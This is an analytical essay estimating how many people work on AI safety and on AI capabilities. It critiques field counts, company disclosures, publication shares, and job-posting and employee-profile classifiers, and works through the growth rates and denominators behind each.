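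Using present sizes makes growth look slower, because the early totals are too high and the final one stays the same. From 2015 to 2025, the technical field grows by 27% a year with present sizes and by 37% with steady growth. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours describes growth of 3,000%, from a few dozen people in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, or about 54% a year. McAleese's two lists give only 22% a year with present sizes, because they already have 224 FTE in 2017.

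Assuming that organisations never change size also means that the model can show growth only when new ones open. The 2025 curves therefore give similar rates for organisations (24% a year) and technical FTE (21%). In 2022, when McAleese assumed that organisations grew steadily, the rates were 14% for organisations and 28% for researchers. McAleese had no record of how large most organisations were in earlier years, so comparing the two posts can't show whether the field has shifted from enlarging its organisations to founding new ones.

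The curve makes recent growth look too slow, because organisations that opened shortly before the count are easy to miss and the data for 2025 was incomplete. When a reader noticed the curve flattening in 2025, McAleese explained that it was only September. Organisations that have closed are also easy to forget, and leaving them out makes the early totals too small and growth look too fast. Encultured AI, for example, had 2 researchers on the 2022 list but does not appear on the 2025 list, even as a closed organisation.

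### Growth between 2022 and 2025

Comparing the two counts avoids back-dating, since McAleese estimated each total at the time. The annual rate is

(604 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26

or 26%, against the fitted 21%. Starting from the unrounded 277 gives 30%. The back-dated series, which has 386 FTE in 2022, gives only 16%. At 16% a year the field doubles in a little under five years, and at 30% in less than three.

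Unfortunately, 26% isn't a clean measurement either, because the two lists contain different organisations. Matching the rows by hand shows where the increase came from:

| Technical organisations | FTE in 2022 | FTE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named on the 2022 list | 197 | 223 |
| Founded by 2022 but not named until 2025 | Unknown | 143 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 |
| "Other" researchers | 80 | No such row |
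| **Total** | **277** | **604** |

The organisations that McAleese named in 2022 grew by only 13% in three years, or about 4% a year. Some of them closed, and others expanded a lot, such as Anthropic, which went from 15 to 40 people. But several of the changes are doubtful. For example, CHAI's count fell by 15, but a CHAI researcher disputed the latest figure.

New organisations account for 238 of the 327 additional FTE, and this growth is mostly real. The middle row is the problem because its groups already existed in 2022, and McAleese either didn't know about them or didn't count them separately. Some of their members may have been among the 80 "Others". If all 143 FTE were already there in 2022 and replaced the "Other" row, the earlier total would have been 340 and growth would have been 21% a year, which matches the fitted rate only by coincidence.

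The missing "Other" row has the opposite effect. The 2025 list has no row for people who work independently, apart from two researchers who have their own rows. If there were still 80 of them and none worked at a listed organisation, the total would be 684 and growth since 2022 would be 35% a year.

One reader compared the fitted 21% with signs that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, and concluded that safety was falling behind. That may be true, but these lists can't establish it, because growth in technical safety could be well below 30% or above it, depending on how one treats the earlier organisations and the independent researchers.

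The non-technical figures are worse. Going from 86 FTE to 500 in three years is growth of about 80% a year, but McAleese reports roughly 30%, based on a straight line fitted to the back-dated data. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and no single rate describes it. Much of the increase also comes from a wider definition. The Leverhulme Centre adds 21 FTE, and AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute add 15 each, though both were founded before 2022 and weren't on the earlier list. Some of the growth is real. The European AI Office, with 50 FTE, opened in 2024, and the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.

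### Do upward revisions prove an undercount?

One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years always went up with each update. In 2022 McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but by 2025 the figure for 2016 was over 100. The reader suggested that each update adds some people who had already been in the field for years but were missing from the list. If so, the current list must also be missing people whom a later update will add. From the size of past revisions, the reader estimated that McAleese was undercounting by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTE in 2025.

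McAleese replied that there were two causes. The new list did include more organisations, but the model had changed as well.

The assumption about how organisations grew explains nearly all of the revision to the 2016 figure. The 2025 list gives 108 FTE for that year if each organisation was already its present size, but only about 34 if each grew steadily, which is consistent with the old estimate of fewer than 50. So this revision, the most striking one, is not evidence that McAleese had overlooked anyone.

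The 2022 count is a better test, because McAleese made it at the time. The organisations that existed then but were missing from the list have 143 FTE today. If they were already that large, and none of their staff were among the "Others", the count of 277 missed 143 FTE, or 52% of its total. If all 80 "Others" worked at these organisations, it missed 63, or 23%. Both figures are probably too high, since some of the organisations must have grown since 2022. If the 2025 count missed a similar share, the technical field would have about 740 to 920 FTE, which is lower than the reader's range.

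This test detects only organisations that McAleese found later. A professor who works on robustness but has never called it AI safety would be missing from both lists. The reader may therefore be right about the size of the undercount, but the CHAI researcher's correction and the BlueDot figure are better evidence that the list misses many people.

### Since September 2025

As of December 2026, McAleese's September 2025 list appears to be the latest public count of the whole field by organisation. The newer estimates that Todd mentioned were unpublished, and Olson's rough count from March 2026 covers only AI companies.

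Carrying the technical total forward by 15 months gives about 730 FTE at 16% a year and 840 at 30%. This assumes growth has continued at one of the earlier rates, and it covers only the kinds of organisation McAleese listed. The range is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about growth, and an error in the starting figure could easily be larger. If the true 2025 total was 50% higher than the list's, as the reader's lower estimate implies, the projection would be about 1,090 to 1,250 FTE.

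## Counting safety staff inside the AI companies

McAleese's 2025 list includes 90 FTE doing technical safety work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Six months later, Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column reportedly put the safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at about 373. In May 2026, a member of OpenAI's board testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI alone. Hiring can explain only a little of the difference between these counts. They probably include different kinds of staff, and outsiders can't easily check them because the largest companies don't publish their team sizes.

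### Reconstructing an organisation chart

An outsider usually starts with team pages. Anthropic, for example, has separate websites for its alignment researchers and its "frontier red team", which tests what models could do if misused. These pages show which teams exist and what they work on, but often not how many people they have. They also leave out anyone who does alignment work from another department, and may still list people who have left.

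Job titles help only when they are specific. Several AI companies call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. Searching LinkedIn for titles containing "safety" would therefore miss many alignment researchers. It would also find people who enforce the rules on how customers may use a chatbot.

Author lists are better evidence of what someone does, since a paper on oversight shows that its authors worked on oversight at least once. But they also include interns, academics from outside the company and engineers who helped for a few weeks, and they miss unpublished work.

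Staff can correct some of these errors, though they tend to know their own team best. One reader, for example, told McAleese that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized" there, but he also said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly at companies that can double in size within a year.

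Reporters sometimes piece together a chart from such sources. The Information, a technology news site, publishes charts of AI companies, and Pasricha writes in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the site's chart of Anthropic documents the people who run the company. A chart of managers can show who leads the safety teams, but readers still have to guess how many people work under each leader. The press also reports resignations and dissolved teams more often than ordinary hiring, so anyone who updates a count from press reports will tend to subtract departures but miss new hires.

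### The Bloomberg count

The opening of Olson's column calls the count "a rough estimate of how these companies are staffed". The rest is behind a paywall, and the figures circulate mainly through summaries. According to Mentat, in *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. That is

373 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 3.4%

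Mentat, a site that comments on news stories, adds that the column gives no counting method or definition of a safety role. Without these, nobody can repeat the count or tell whether it is too high or too low. The number 373 also looks too precise for a rough estimate.

Mentat lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though these figures may not come from Olson. If they do, Olson's count would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, about 2.4 times McAleese's 70. McAleese counted only 20 at OpenAI and Meta combined, so the two counts for OpenAI would differ by a factor of at least ten. A few overlooked researchers would be unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the larger OpenAI figure more likely includes whole departments that McAleese left out.

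The base of 11,000 is everyone the companies employ. Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (February 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at about 2,000, and Briefly's extract, *Olson: Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, puts OpenAI's at twice that. Together, the two companies would account for about 6,000 of the 11,000. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on Olson's March column, gives about 1,500 for Anthropic and 4,500 for OpenAI. The total is the same, so the disagreement hardly affects the combined share. It would matter for a single company's share. For example, 60 safety staff at Anthropic would be 3% of 2,000 employees but 4% of 1,500.

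### What the companies have disclosed

The companies could settle much of this themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a survey. The survey asks any company with teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" to name the teams, describe their work and estimate their technical FTEs. The answers are in the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

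| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey response | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | Question left blank | Question left blank |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 4 FTE | Question left blank | No survey response |
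| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Declined as confidential | 20–30 FTE | 10 or more FTE |

Only xAI and Z.ai have ever given a number for their safety staff. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that three of the seven companies the institute assessed in July 2025 responded to its survey. A year later five of nine responded, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The response rate has improved, but the three companies with most of the staff in Olson's count still give no number.

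Companies answering the survey must also count each person once, under their primary team. This prevents double counting, but the result is closer to a headcount of safety teams than to a true FTE figure, because it doesn't account for how people divide their time.

xAI's answer shows how hard it is to get from even a tiny safety team to a number for alignment. Three of its four FTEs did a mixture of long-term research and immediate improvements, such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers that filter harmful requests. The fourth worked only on immediate product safety. The alignment part could be anything up to three. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, but xAI had not answered the survey that time, so the finding does not establish that the team had shrunk to nothing.

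The most informative number came from a courtroom. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at openai* (2026), a copy of The Verge's live coverage, lists the groups that Kolter described:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which deals with OpenAI's framework for severe risks
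- alignment, which helps to train models in ways that "align with human values"
- model policy, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

Kolter is in a much better position to know than a columnist or a forum reader, and the figure was given in court. But the coverage doesn't break the 200 down by group, so it doesn't show how many are alignment researchers.

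### Who counts, and out of whom

Companies define safety work differently, even when they answer the same question. Meta's list of technical safety teams in 2026 included its AI Security Team, while OpenAI instead described its security work in a box for additional remarks. Anthropic included its safeguards teams, which deal partly with misuse. Z.ai's answer of December 2025 included its post-training team, which would normally do much of the work of making a model useful as well as safe.

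Four kinds of staff cause most of the trouble:

- *Trust and safety* staff deal with harmful uses and users, for example by investigating accounts that run scams. They prevent harm from AI but usually don't change what a model tries to do.
- *Security* staff may protect a model from thieves or protect the office network from ordinary hackers. Only the first has much to do with AI safety.
- *Red-teamers* attack a model to find its weaknesses. As with evaluators, only some of them are looking for misalignment.
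- *Policy* staff may write rules for the model's behaviour or lobby governments about regulation, and the title often doesn't reveal which.

OpenAI's model policy team is hard to classify. Its specification describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and alignment researchers need a target like this to train towards. But writing a specification is different from getting a model to follow it, so a strict count of alignment researchers would leave the team out.

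The percentage of staff who work on safety depends as much on which employees are in the denominator as on who counts as safety staff. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, including 600 research staff. Of the research staff, 30 work on alignment and 20 on evaluations and red-teaming. Another 110 employees outside research work on trust and safety, security and policy.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all 2,000 employees | Share of 600 research staff |
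|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 30 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Plus evaluations and red-teaming | 50 | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Plus trust and safety, security and policy | 160 | 8% | 26.7% |

The last figure is wrong because most of the 160 are not part of the base. The other five all correctly describe the same company, with safety shares ranging from 1.5% to 8.3%.

Research staff are the better base for comparing research effort, because salespeople don't do capabilities research. Olson's complaint is closer to a question about how the company as a whole spends its money, and for that all employees are the better base. If half of the 11,000 people in Olson's base do no research or engineering, and the 373 are all researchers or engineers, counting only researchers and engineers raises the share from 3.4% to 6.8%.

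Sales staff also lower the safety share more at some companies than at others. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* put sales and related roles at about 40% of vacancies at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but at only 6% at Google DeepMind, which leaves distribution to the rest of Google. Vacancies are not staff, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Google DeepMind employs far fewer salespeople. Dividing safety staff by all employees would then make its safety share look better than those of the other two. But the count of its safety staff would miss people elsewhere in Google who deal with misuse of Google's AI products. These differences make a share pooled across the companies hard to interpret, and pooling also hides how few safety staff some of them have.

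Safety staff can become a smaller share of a company's employees even if no safety researcher leaves. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in advertisements for roles that bring products to market. Intelligibberish reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%. OpenAI would have to hire about 156 more safety staff to keep the share unchanged. Whether the drop would be bad news depends on what the new employees do. If they all worked in sales, the balance between safety and capabilities research would not change.

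### When teams dissolve or change their names

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and moved its seven members to other parts of the company, according to Intelligibberish. (This was not the team of about seven that Aschenbrenner mentioned in 2023.) The team's task was to make sure that the company's work benefited humanity, a much broader goal than getting models to do what people intend. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and now studies how the world will change in response to AI. A count based on team names would record a loss of seven alignment staff, though a count based on the aim of the work might never have included any of them.

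It is harder to judge the closure of OpenAI's AGI readiness team and its superalignment team, which was set up in 2023 to work out how to align superintelligent AI. Kolter testified that other teams are now doing some of the two teams' research. A count that removed both teams and added nothing would therefore be too low, but "some" also implies that the rest of the work stopped or that its fate is unknown. In the same trial, a former OpenAI safety researcher said she left because the company's safety teams had slowly eroded, according to a news report reposted by Sarkariforms. Both accounts can be true, since research can continue after a team closes even if fewer people do it. Neither account gives the before-and-after numbers needed to show how much was lost.

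Counting safety staff by team name can give badly wrong totals. In a hypothetical example, a company closes a safety team of 20. Eight members continue the same research in product teams, five switch to capabilities work and seven leave. The company then renames an existing group of 15 content moderators "AI Safety". A count by team name would show safety staff falling from 20 to 15, but the number of people doing the research fell from 20 to 8. Without the renaming, the count by team name would have dropped to zero, missing the eight who still do the research.

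Z.ai may be a real example. In its answer of December 2025, the company counted 20 to 30 FTE across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Seven months later it listed a single Safety Center with "10+" FTE working on immediate product safety. The company may have stopped counting its post-training staff, and "10+" has no upper limit, so the apparent halving of safety staff may not be real.

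Even a longer list of teams is weak evidence of growth. OpenAI named seven research areas in December 2025 and eight in July 2026. The added area was preparedness, which was hardly new work, since OpenAI had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

Tracking people instead of teams distinguishes a reorganisation from a real loss of safety staff. Someone with a list of a team's members can use papers, profiles and the members' own statements to check what each of them is working on a year later. This takes much longer than tracking teams, and it is impossible for members whose names were never public.

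### Inferring the share from publications

When staff are hard to count, one alternative is to count their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) did this for three companies, using 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Publications counted as safety research if their safety probability rounded to one. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share of its publications had changed over time.

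Because there were three categories, rounding could exclude a paper from the safety count even when safety was its most likely topic. For example, a title with a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% of capabilities and 25% of something else would not count. The model's only input was the title, so it could easily misclassify a safety paper whose title was playful or purely technical.

Finke found that the safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, and suggested someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic on current output alone might rank them equally. That contradicts the usual view of Anthropic as the company most devoted to safety. Finke was cautious about this result. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and OpenAI had only 59 posts, about six a year, so one or two could visibly move its curve. A paper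 in an index is also a much smaller event than a post on a company's front page, and Finke thought OpenAI set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic did.

Readers of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found two larger problems. One was that Finke had not included Anthropic's separate alignment website, where many of its safety posts appear exclusively. This makes Anthropic's measured share of safety research too low. It could also make that share appear to fall when it hasn't, if Anthropic's researchers have moved more of their posts there over time. Finke accepted the correction and planned a second version. By then the main blogs had also become a worse source for OpenAI, which opened its own alignment blog in December 2025.

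The other problem, which adding a website can't fix, is that the companies publish selectively. A reader pointed out that they publish little of the research that makes their leading models more capable, since it would help competitors, but are freer to publish safety research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look lower than those of the other two. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to be published after about six months and asked whether filtering the public data would be enough. The reader replied that answering the question would require data that is not public.

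Secrecy can distort the share a great deal. Say that a company has 20 safety researchers, who each publish one paper a year, and 180 capabilities researchers, who publish one paper a year for every ten of them. The safety share of publications is

20 ÷ (20 + 18) ≈ 53%

although safety researchers are only 10% of the research staff. If the company then allows twice as many capabilities papers, the share drops to 20 ÷ (20 + 36), or about 36%, without anyone changing jobs. Finke considered something like this for Anthropic, where the people behind products such as its coding tool may simply have become more vocal.

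Finke proposed using preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) and weighting each by its number of authors. That would stop a short blog post from counting as much as a project that occupied 30 people for a year. It would still miss unpublished capabilities research, so it would probably still overstate the share of researchers' time spent on safety. Trends within one company are a little more reliable than comparisons between companies, but only while the company's rules on what staff may publish stay the same.

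## Job postings, employee profiles and the size of the capabilities workforce

Calculating the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers also requires a count of capabilities researchers, and there are far too many to list organisation by organisation. Labour economists estimate the size of such workforces from job advertisements, which show whom employers want to hire, and from online career profiles, which show who already has a job.

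### What a count of job postings measures

To take a census of job postings, a researcher first collects advertisements, either from a data company that gathers them across the web or directly from employers' recruitment pages. The researcher then removes duplicates, because employers often advertise one vacancy on several sites or in several cities. Finally, the researcher decides from each posting's title and text whether the job belongs to the field, and counts those that do.

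The number of job postings measures how much employers want to hire. Denain and Hutcheson, who collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and other leading companies in March 2026, point out that one advertisement for a "Research Engineer" might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. A team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. CSET warns of "ghost jobs" that employers never mean to fill, vacancies they never advertise, and descriptions copied from a template that don't match the daily work. Postings also miss internal moves. When OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, seven people changed jobs without anyone needing to post a vacancy.

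Vacancies are a poor guide to an organisation's size. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the recruitment systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. The project's *Coverage roster* lists 24 of them at Goodfire and 3 at METR. Yet McAleese's 2025 list gave the two similar staff numbers, with 29 FTE at Goodfire and 31 at METR. Estimating staff from vacancies would have made Goodfire eight times as large as METR.

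Collecting job postings repeatedly helps a little. The research group Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, according to its page *Leading AI companies*. Unlike a single snapshot, a daily record can show how long a vacancy stayed open and whether it was reposted, but it can't show whether anyone was hired.

### What employee profiles measure

Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover people who already have jobs, so they can be used to estimate the size of the current workforce, which job postings don't show. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, used them to count AI professionals around the world. It started from a September 2025 dataset of 616 million people, compiled by the company Revelio Labs, and used a language model to sort profiles into three tiers. Tier 0 is people who know about AI but work in non-technical or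 adjacent jobs, tier 1 is software and data professionals, and tier 2 is people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models.

The result was about 1.6 million people in 84 countries, but only tier 2 resembles a workforce that builds advanced AI. Tier 2 made up 15% of the total in Germany (about 17,000 of some 117,000 people) and 14% in San Francisco. If these shares held everywhere, tier 2 would have roughly 230,000 people. The worldwide share is probably lower, because India has the most people in tiers 0 and 1 but fewer than the United States in tier 2.

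The dataset has poor coverage of China, where fewer people use the sites that Revelio draws on. Profiles can also be out of date or flattering. Interface checked the language model against 100 profiles sorted by hand, and the model sorted 80% of them correctly. Interface considers this accurate enough for overall trends, but it may not be accurate enough to estimate the size of a small tier. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 profiles belong in tier 2, that the model is right 80% of the time in every tier, and that each mistake moves someone into or out of tier 2. The model would find 120 of the 150 and wrongly add 170 others, for a total of 290, nearly twice the real number. This is the worst case, since some mistakes only confuse tiers 0 and 1.

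### CSET's definition and classifier

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study for CSET, combined job postings with employee profiles to count the people who build AI in the United States. It defines AI development jobs as roles that require specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and "directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems". Development includes designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling and deploying, and "AI systems" covers applications as well as the models inside them.

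To apply the definition, experts asked whether each posted job contributes directly to building AI systems and whether it requires technical AI skills. They included the job if the answer to the first question was yes and excluded it if the answer was no. If the answer was maybe, they included the job only if it clearly required AI skills. This rule is looser than the written definition, which seems to require both. For example, a project manager on an AI development team counts, but a cloud database administrator does not, because CSET regards that job as general support.

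The experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand and found 230 AI development jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita needed far more examples to train a classifier, so they wrote over 60 rules that label postings automatically. Some rules checked for wording that suggested an AI job, such as "build machine learning pipelines", or a different kind of job, such as the title "attorney". Others used a language model to judge the main duties, which helped separate a business analyst who helps to develop an AI product from one who builds dashboards. Software then weighed the rules against each other and gave 50,000 postings provisional labels, which the researchers used to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

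They ran this classifier on 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It selected 1.6 million, or about 0.3%. Of these, 331,445 were from 2025, about 0.8% of that year's postings.

### How far to trust the 331,445

For the test, the researchers hand-labelled another 108 postings. Their published precision and recall imply these results:

| | Classifier chose "AI development" | Classifier chose "other" |
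|---|---|---|
| Experts chose "AI development" | 43 | 2 |
| Experts chose "other" | 7 | 56 |

Precision was 43 out of 50, or 86%, and recall was 43 out of 45, or 95.6%. The classifier was right about 99 of the 108 postings, an overall accuracy of 91.7%, which the study mislabels as the F1 score. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.5% for AI development jobs.

The precision estimate is based on only 50 postings, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 74% to 93%. A bigger problem is that the test postings were not typical. About 42% of them were AI development jobs, because the researchers drew extra postings that mention AI or machine learning. Fewer than 1% of all US postings in 2025 were AI development jobs, so mistakes about other jobs matter much more in the full count than in the test.

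In the test, the classifier wrongly selected 7 of the 63 other jobs, or 11%. At that rate it would have wrongly selected more than 4 million of the roughly 41 million postings in 2025, but it selected only 331,445 in total, so it must make mistakes far less often on advertisements for nurses and drivers than on the hard cases in the test. The study does not measure how much less often. If the classifier wrongly selected 0.2% of the other jobs, about 82,000 of the 331,445 postings would be mistakes, or one in four. Checking a few hundred of the selected postings by hand would give a much better estimate of precision.

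### From postings to 519,000 people

To get from postings to people, Rathinam and Kinoshita made a separate calculation for each occupation and added up the results:

AI developers in an occupation = people employed in it × share of its postings that are for AI development

Since 2010, for example, 52% of postings for data scientists have been for AI development. At that share, every 100,000 data scientists would add 52,000 AI developers to the total. The employment figures come from profiles compiled by Lightcast, which also supplied the postings. The total for all occupations was about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of employed Americans.

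The 519,000 figure is therefore based on the assumption that AI development is as common among an occupation's existing staff as in its job postings, rather than on a count of profiles that describe AI development. Rathinam and Kinoshita note that related studies do something similar, but that nobody has tested the assumption directly for AI roles.

This method overestimates the number of AI workers wherever AI teams are growing faster than the rest of an occupation. For example, suppose 200 of an occupation's 1,000 workers build AI, and in one year employers advertise 60 jobs on the fast-growing AI teams and 80 elsewhere. AI development accounts for 60 of the 140 postings, or 43%, so the method estimates about 430 AI developers instead of 200. Recruiting AI specialists through personal contacts would lower the estimate. But AI hiring has grown quickly, so 519,000 is more likely to be too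 high than too low, at least under CSET's own definition.

### Why earlier counts were higher

CSET's previous method produced far larger numbers because it counted everyone in occupations that contribute to AI. On the same data, it gives 80 million postings since 2010 and nearly 28 million current workers, about 50 times the new totals. The new study shows that occupation is a coarse measure of AI work. About 94% of postings for machine learning engineers were for AI development, compared with 66% of those for AI engineers and barely half of those for data scientists. Many of the rest were for ordinary software jobs or involved teaching clients about AI.

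The other common method, used by Stanford, the OECD and the Brookings Institution, counts a job as AI work if it lists at least one skill from a long list of AI skills. It picks up new tools quickly, but it also includes people for whom AI is a small part of the job. Counting every posting that mentions AI is broader still. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that only 52% of US postings mentioning AI between July 2024 and June 2025 referred to building AI tools or using AI models directly. Another 14% mentioned using AI in recruitment, so a nursing vacancy could be counted as an AI job because the hospital screens applicants with AI. About a quarter did not make clear what the employer wanted AI for.

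The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* explains that CSET's public tool has switched from occupations to the new classifier. Anyone who compares the tool's old and new figures could wrongly conclude that most of the American AI workforce had disappeared.

### A ladder of denominators

People who compare alignment researchers with "the rest of AI" can choose among several very different groups.

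One measure of the capabilities workforce is the staff of the frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database includes their staff counts. The 2025 figures, plus about 3,000 people for Meta's superintelligence unit, total a little over 17,000. Epoch AI tries to include all permanent full-time staff at companies such as OpenAI, but only the main AI division at Google, so it leaves out many Google employees in supporting roles. The database omits Alibaba. In *AI Companies Documentation* (2025), You, Croxton and colleagues explain that they rate each figure by its source, with official statements above press reports.

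This total goes out of date quickly. At some frontier companies, the number of employees is at least doubling every year, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*. To estimate recent staff numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI, Epoch AI had to assume that they had kept growing at their average rate over the previous six months.

Most of these employees are probably not researchers. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If the 17,000 had the same mix of jobs, about 1,200 to 2,000 of them would be researchers. The real number is probably higher. The share of open roles in sales had risen sharply over the previous year, so salespeople probably make up a smaller share of existing staff than of open roles. Many engineers also help build new models without being called researchers.

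A second group is the 4,622 researchers whom the think tank MacroPolo identified from leading AI conferences for its Global AI Talent Tracker, using 2022 data. MacroPolo described them as the top 20% of AI research talent, which, taken literally, implies about 23,000 AI researchers in total. But publishing at a selective conference only shows how someone compares with others who submit papers there, so this estimate is likely to miss researchers who never submit any.

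Counts of everyone who writes AI papers vary the most. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) announced a study by Daniel Hook based on a large database of publications from 2000 to 2024. Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* gives Hook's numbers as 30,000 AI researchers in China, 20,000 in the EU and 10,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 220,520 AI "authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, 22 times Hook's figure. Stanford's data also cover people who release datasets and models, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. The 21 countries in Stanford's chart total about 523,000 people, not including China.

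Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* describes a study of nearly 200,000 AI researchers by a United Nations office and the company Dongbi Data. The Asia Business Daily reports that the study covers papers from 2015 to 2024. It could still include someone who published in 2015 and then left the field, so 200,000 is not the number of researchers active today.

| Group | Estimate | Place and date | Source |
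|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at frontier companies | About 17,000 | Selected companies, 2025 | Epoch AI, with Meta's unit added |
| Elite conference researchers | 4,622, or 23,000 if they are the top fifth | Worldwide, 2022 | MacroPolo |
| AI researchers who publish | 60,000 | China, the EU and the US, published in 2025 | Hook, for Digital Science |
| AI authors and inventors | About 523,000 | 21 countries without China, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
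| AI developers | About 519,000 | United States, March 2026 | Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| AI professionals, all tiers | About 1.6 million | 84 countries with little data on China, September 2025 | Interface |

None of these figures is a count of people who do capabilities work. If capabilities work means making AI more powerful *or useful*, most of CSET's AI developers do it, including an engineer who adapts an existing model for an insurance company. If it means advancing what the best models can do, only a small fraction of those developers would qualify, and many AI authors wouldn't. Stanford HAI lists healthcare and bioinformatics among the authors' most common specialisms, and a model that reads X-rays does little to advance AI in general. The frontier companies have the highest concentration of people doing capabilities work in the strict sense, but the total of 17,000 also includes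 their lawyers, sales staff and safety researchers.

All six groups can include alignment researchers. CSET's experts, for instance, would include someone who fine-tunes models to be more honest. This overlap barely changes a ratio when alignment researchers are a tiny share of the total, but including salespeople or insurance engineers in the total changes it a lot.

The best denominator depends on who is in the numerator. For technical safety staff at the frontier companies, the right comparison is the number of researchers and engineers at those companies, but nobody publishes that number. If the denominator is CSET's 519,000, the numerator should include everyone in the United States who does technical alignment work in any company, not just the staff of specialist institutes.

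### Advertisements for safety jobs

The longest record of safety vacancies comes from the 80,000 Hours job board, whose staff choose each listing by hand. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a 67% increase, with a record high in January 2025. Some of the increase may be because 80,000 Hours has, by its own account, become better at finding jobs to add. It also suspects that its board covers nonprofit jobs more fully than others, and that employers often fill senior roles without advertising.

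Zurek (2026) analysed the board's AI safety and security listings from March 2023 to March 2026 in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. If both analyses cover the same kinds of job, the monthly averages imply that about 1,870 of the 3,654 listings appeared by the end of 2024. That leaves about 1,790, or 125 a month, from January 2025 to early March 2026. On that assumption, vacancies were still growing, but much more slowly than in 2024.

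The listings cover far more than alignment. Only 43% required research skills, and some of those were for policy research. At AI companies, information security was the most common requirement, in 314 of 645 listings, compared with 239 for research. A rise in "safety jobs" at these companies could therefore reflect more hiring for information security.

The listings are also hard to convert into a number of people. Of the 1,571 that asked for research skills, 414 also asked for policy skills, which leaves 1,157 that might be technical research. McAleese's technical total rose by 327 FTE between 2022 and 2025, a period as long as the one the listings cover but starting about six months earlier. That is about 3.5 listings for each additional FTE. Employers may have been replacing people who left, advertising the same job twice or failing to hire, and some of the jobs were probably outside the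 scope of McAleese's list. Zurek did not remove repeat listings and could not check how often one listing stood for several jobs.

The AIS Hiring Snapshot includes every vacancy at its eight organisations, so nobody has to judge which listings to count. But it misses any organisation without a public recruitment feed that software can read, and it includes jobs that have nothing to do with research. It also keeps Anthropic separate because most of the company's vacancies aren't safety work, and at a company like that someone has to pick out the safety jobs.

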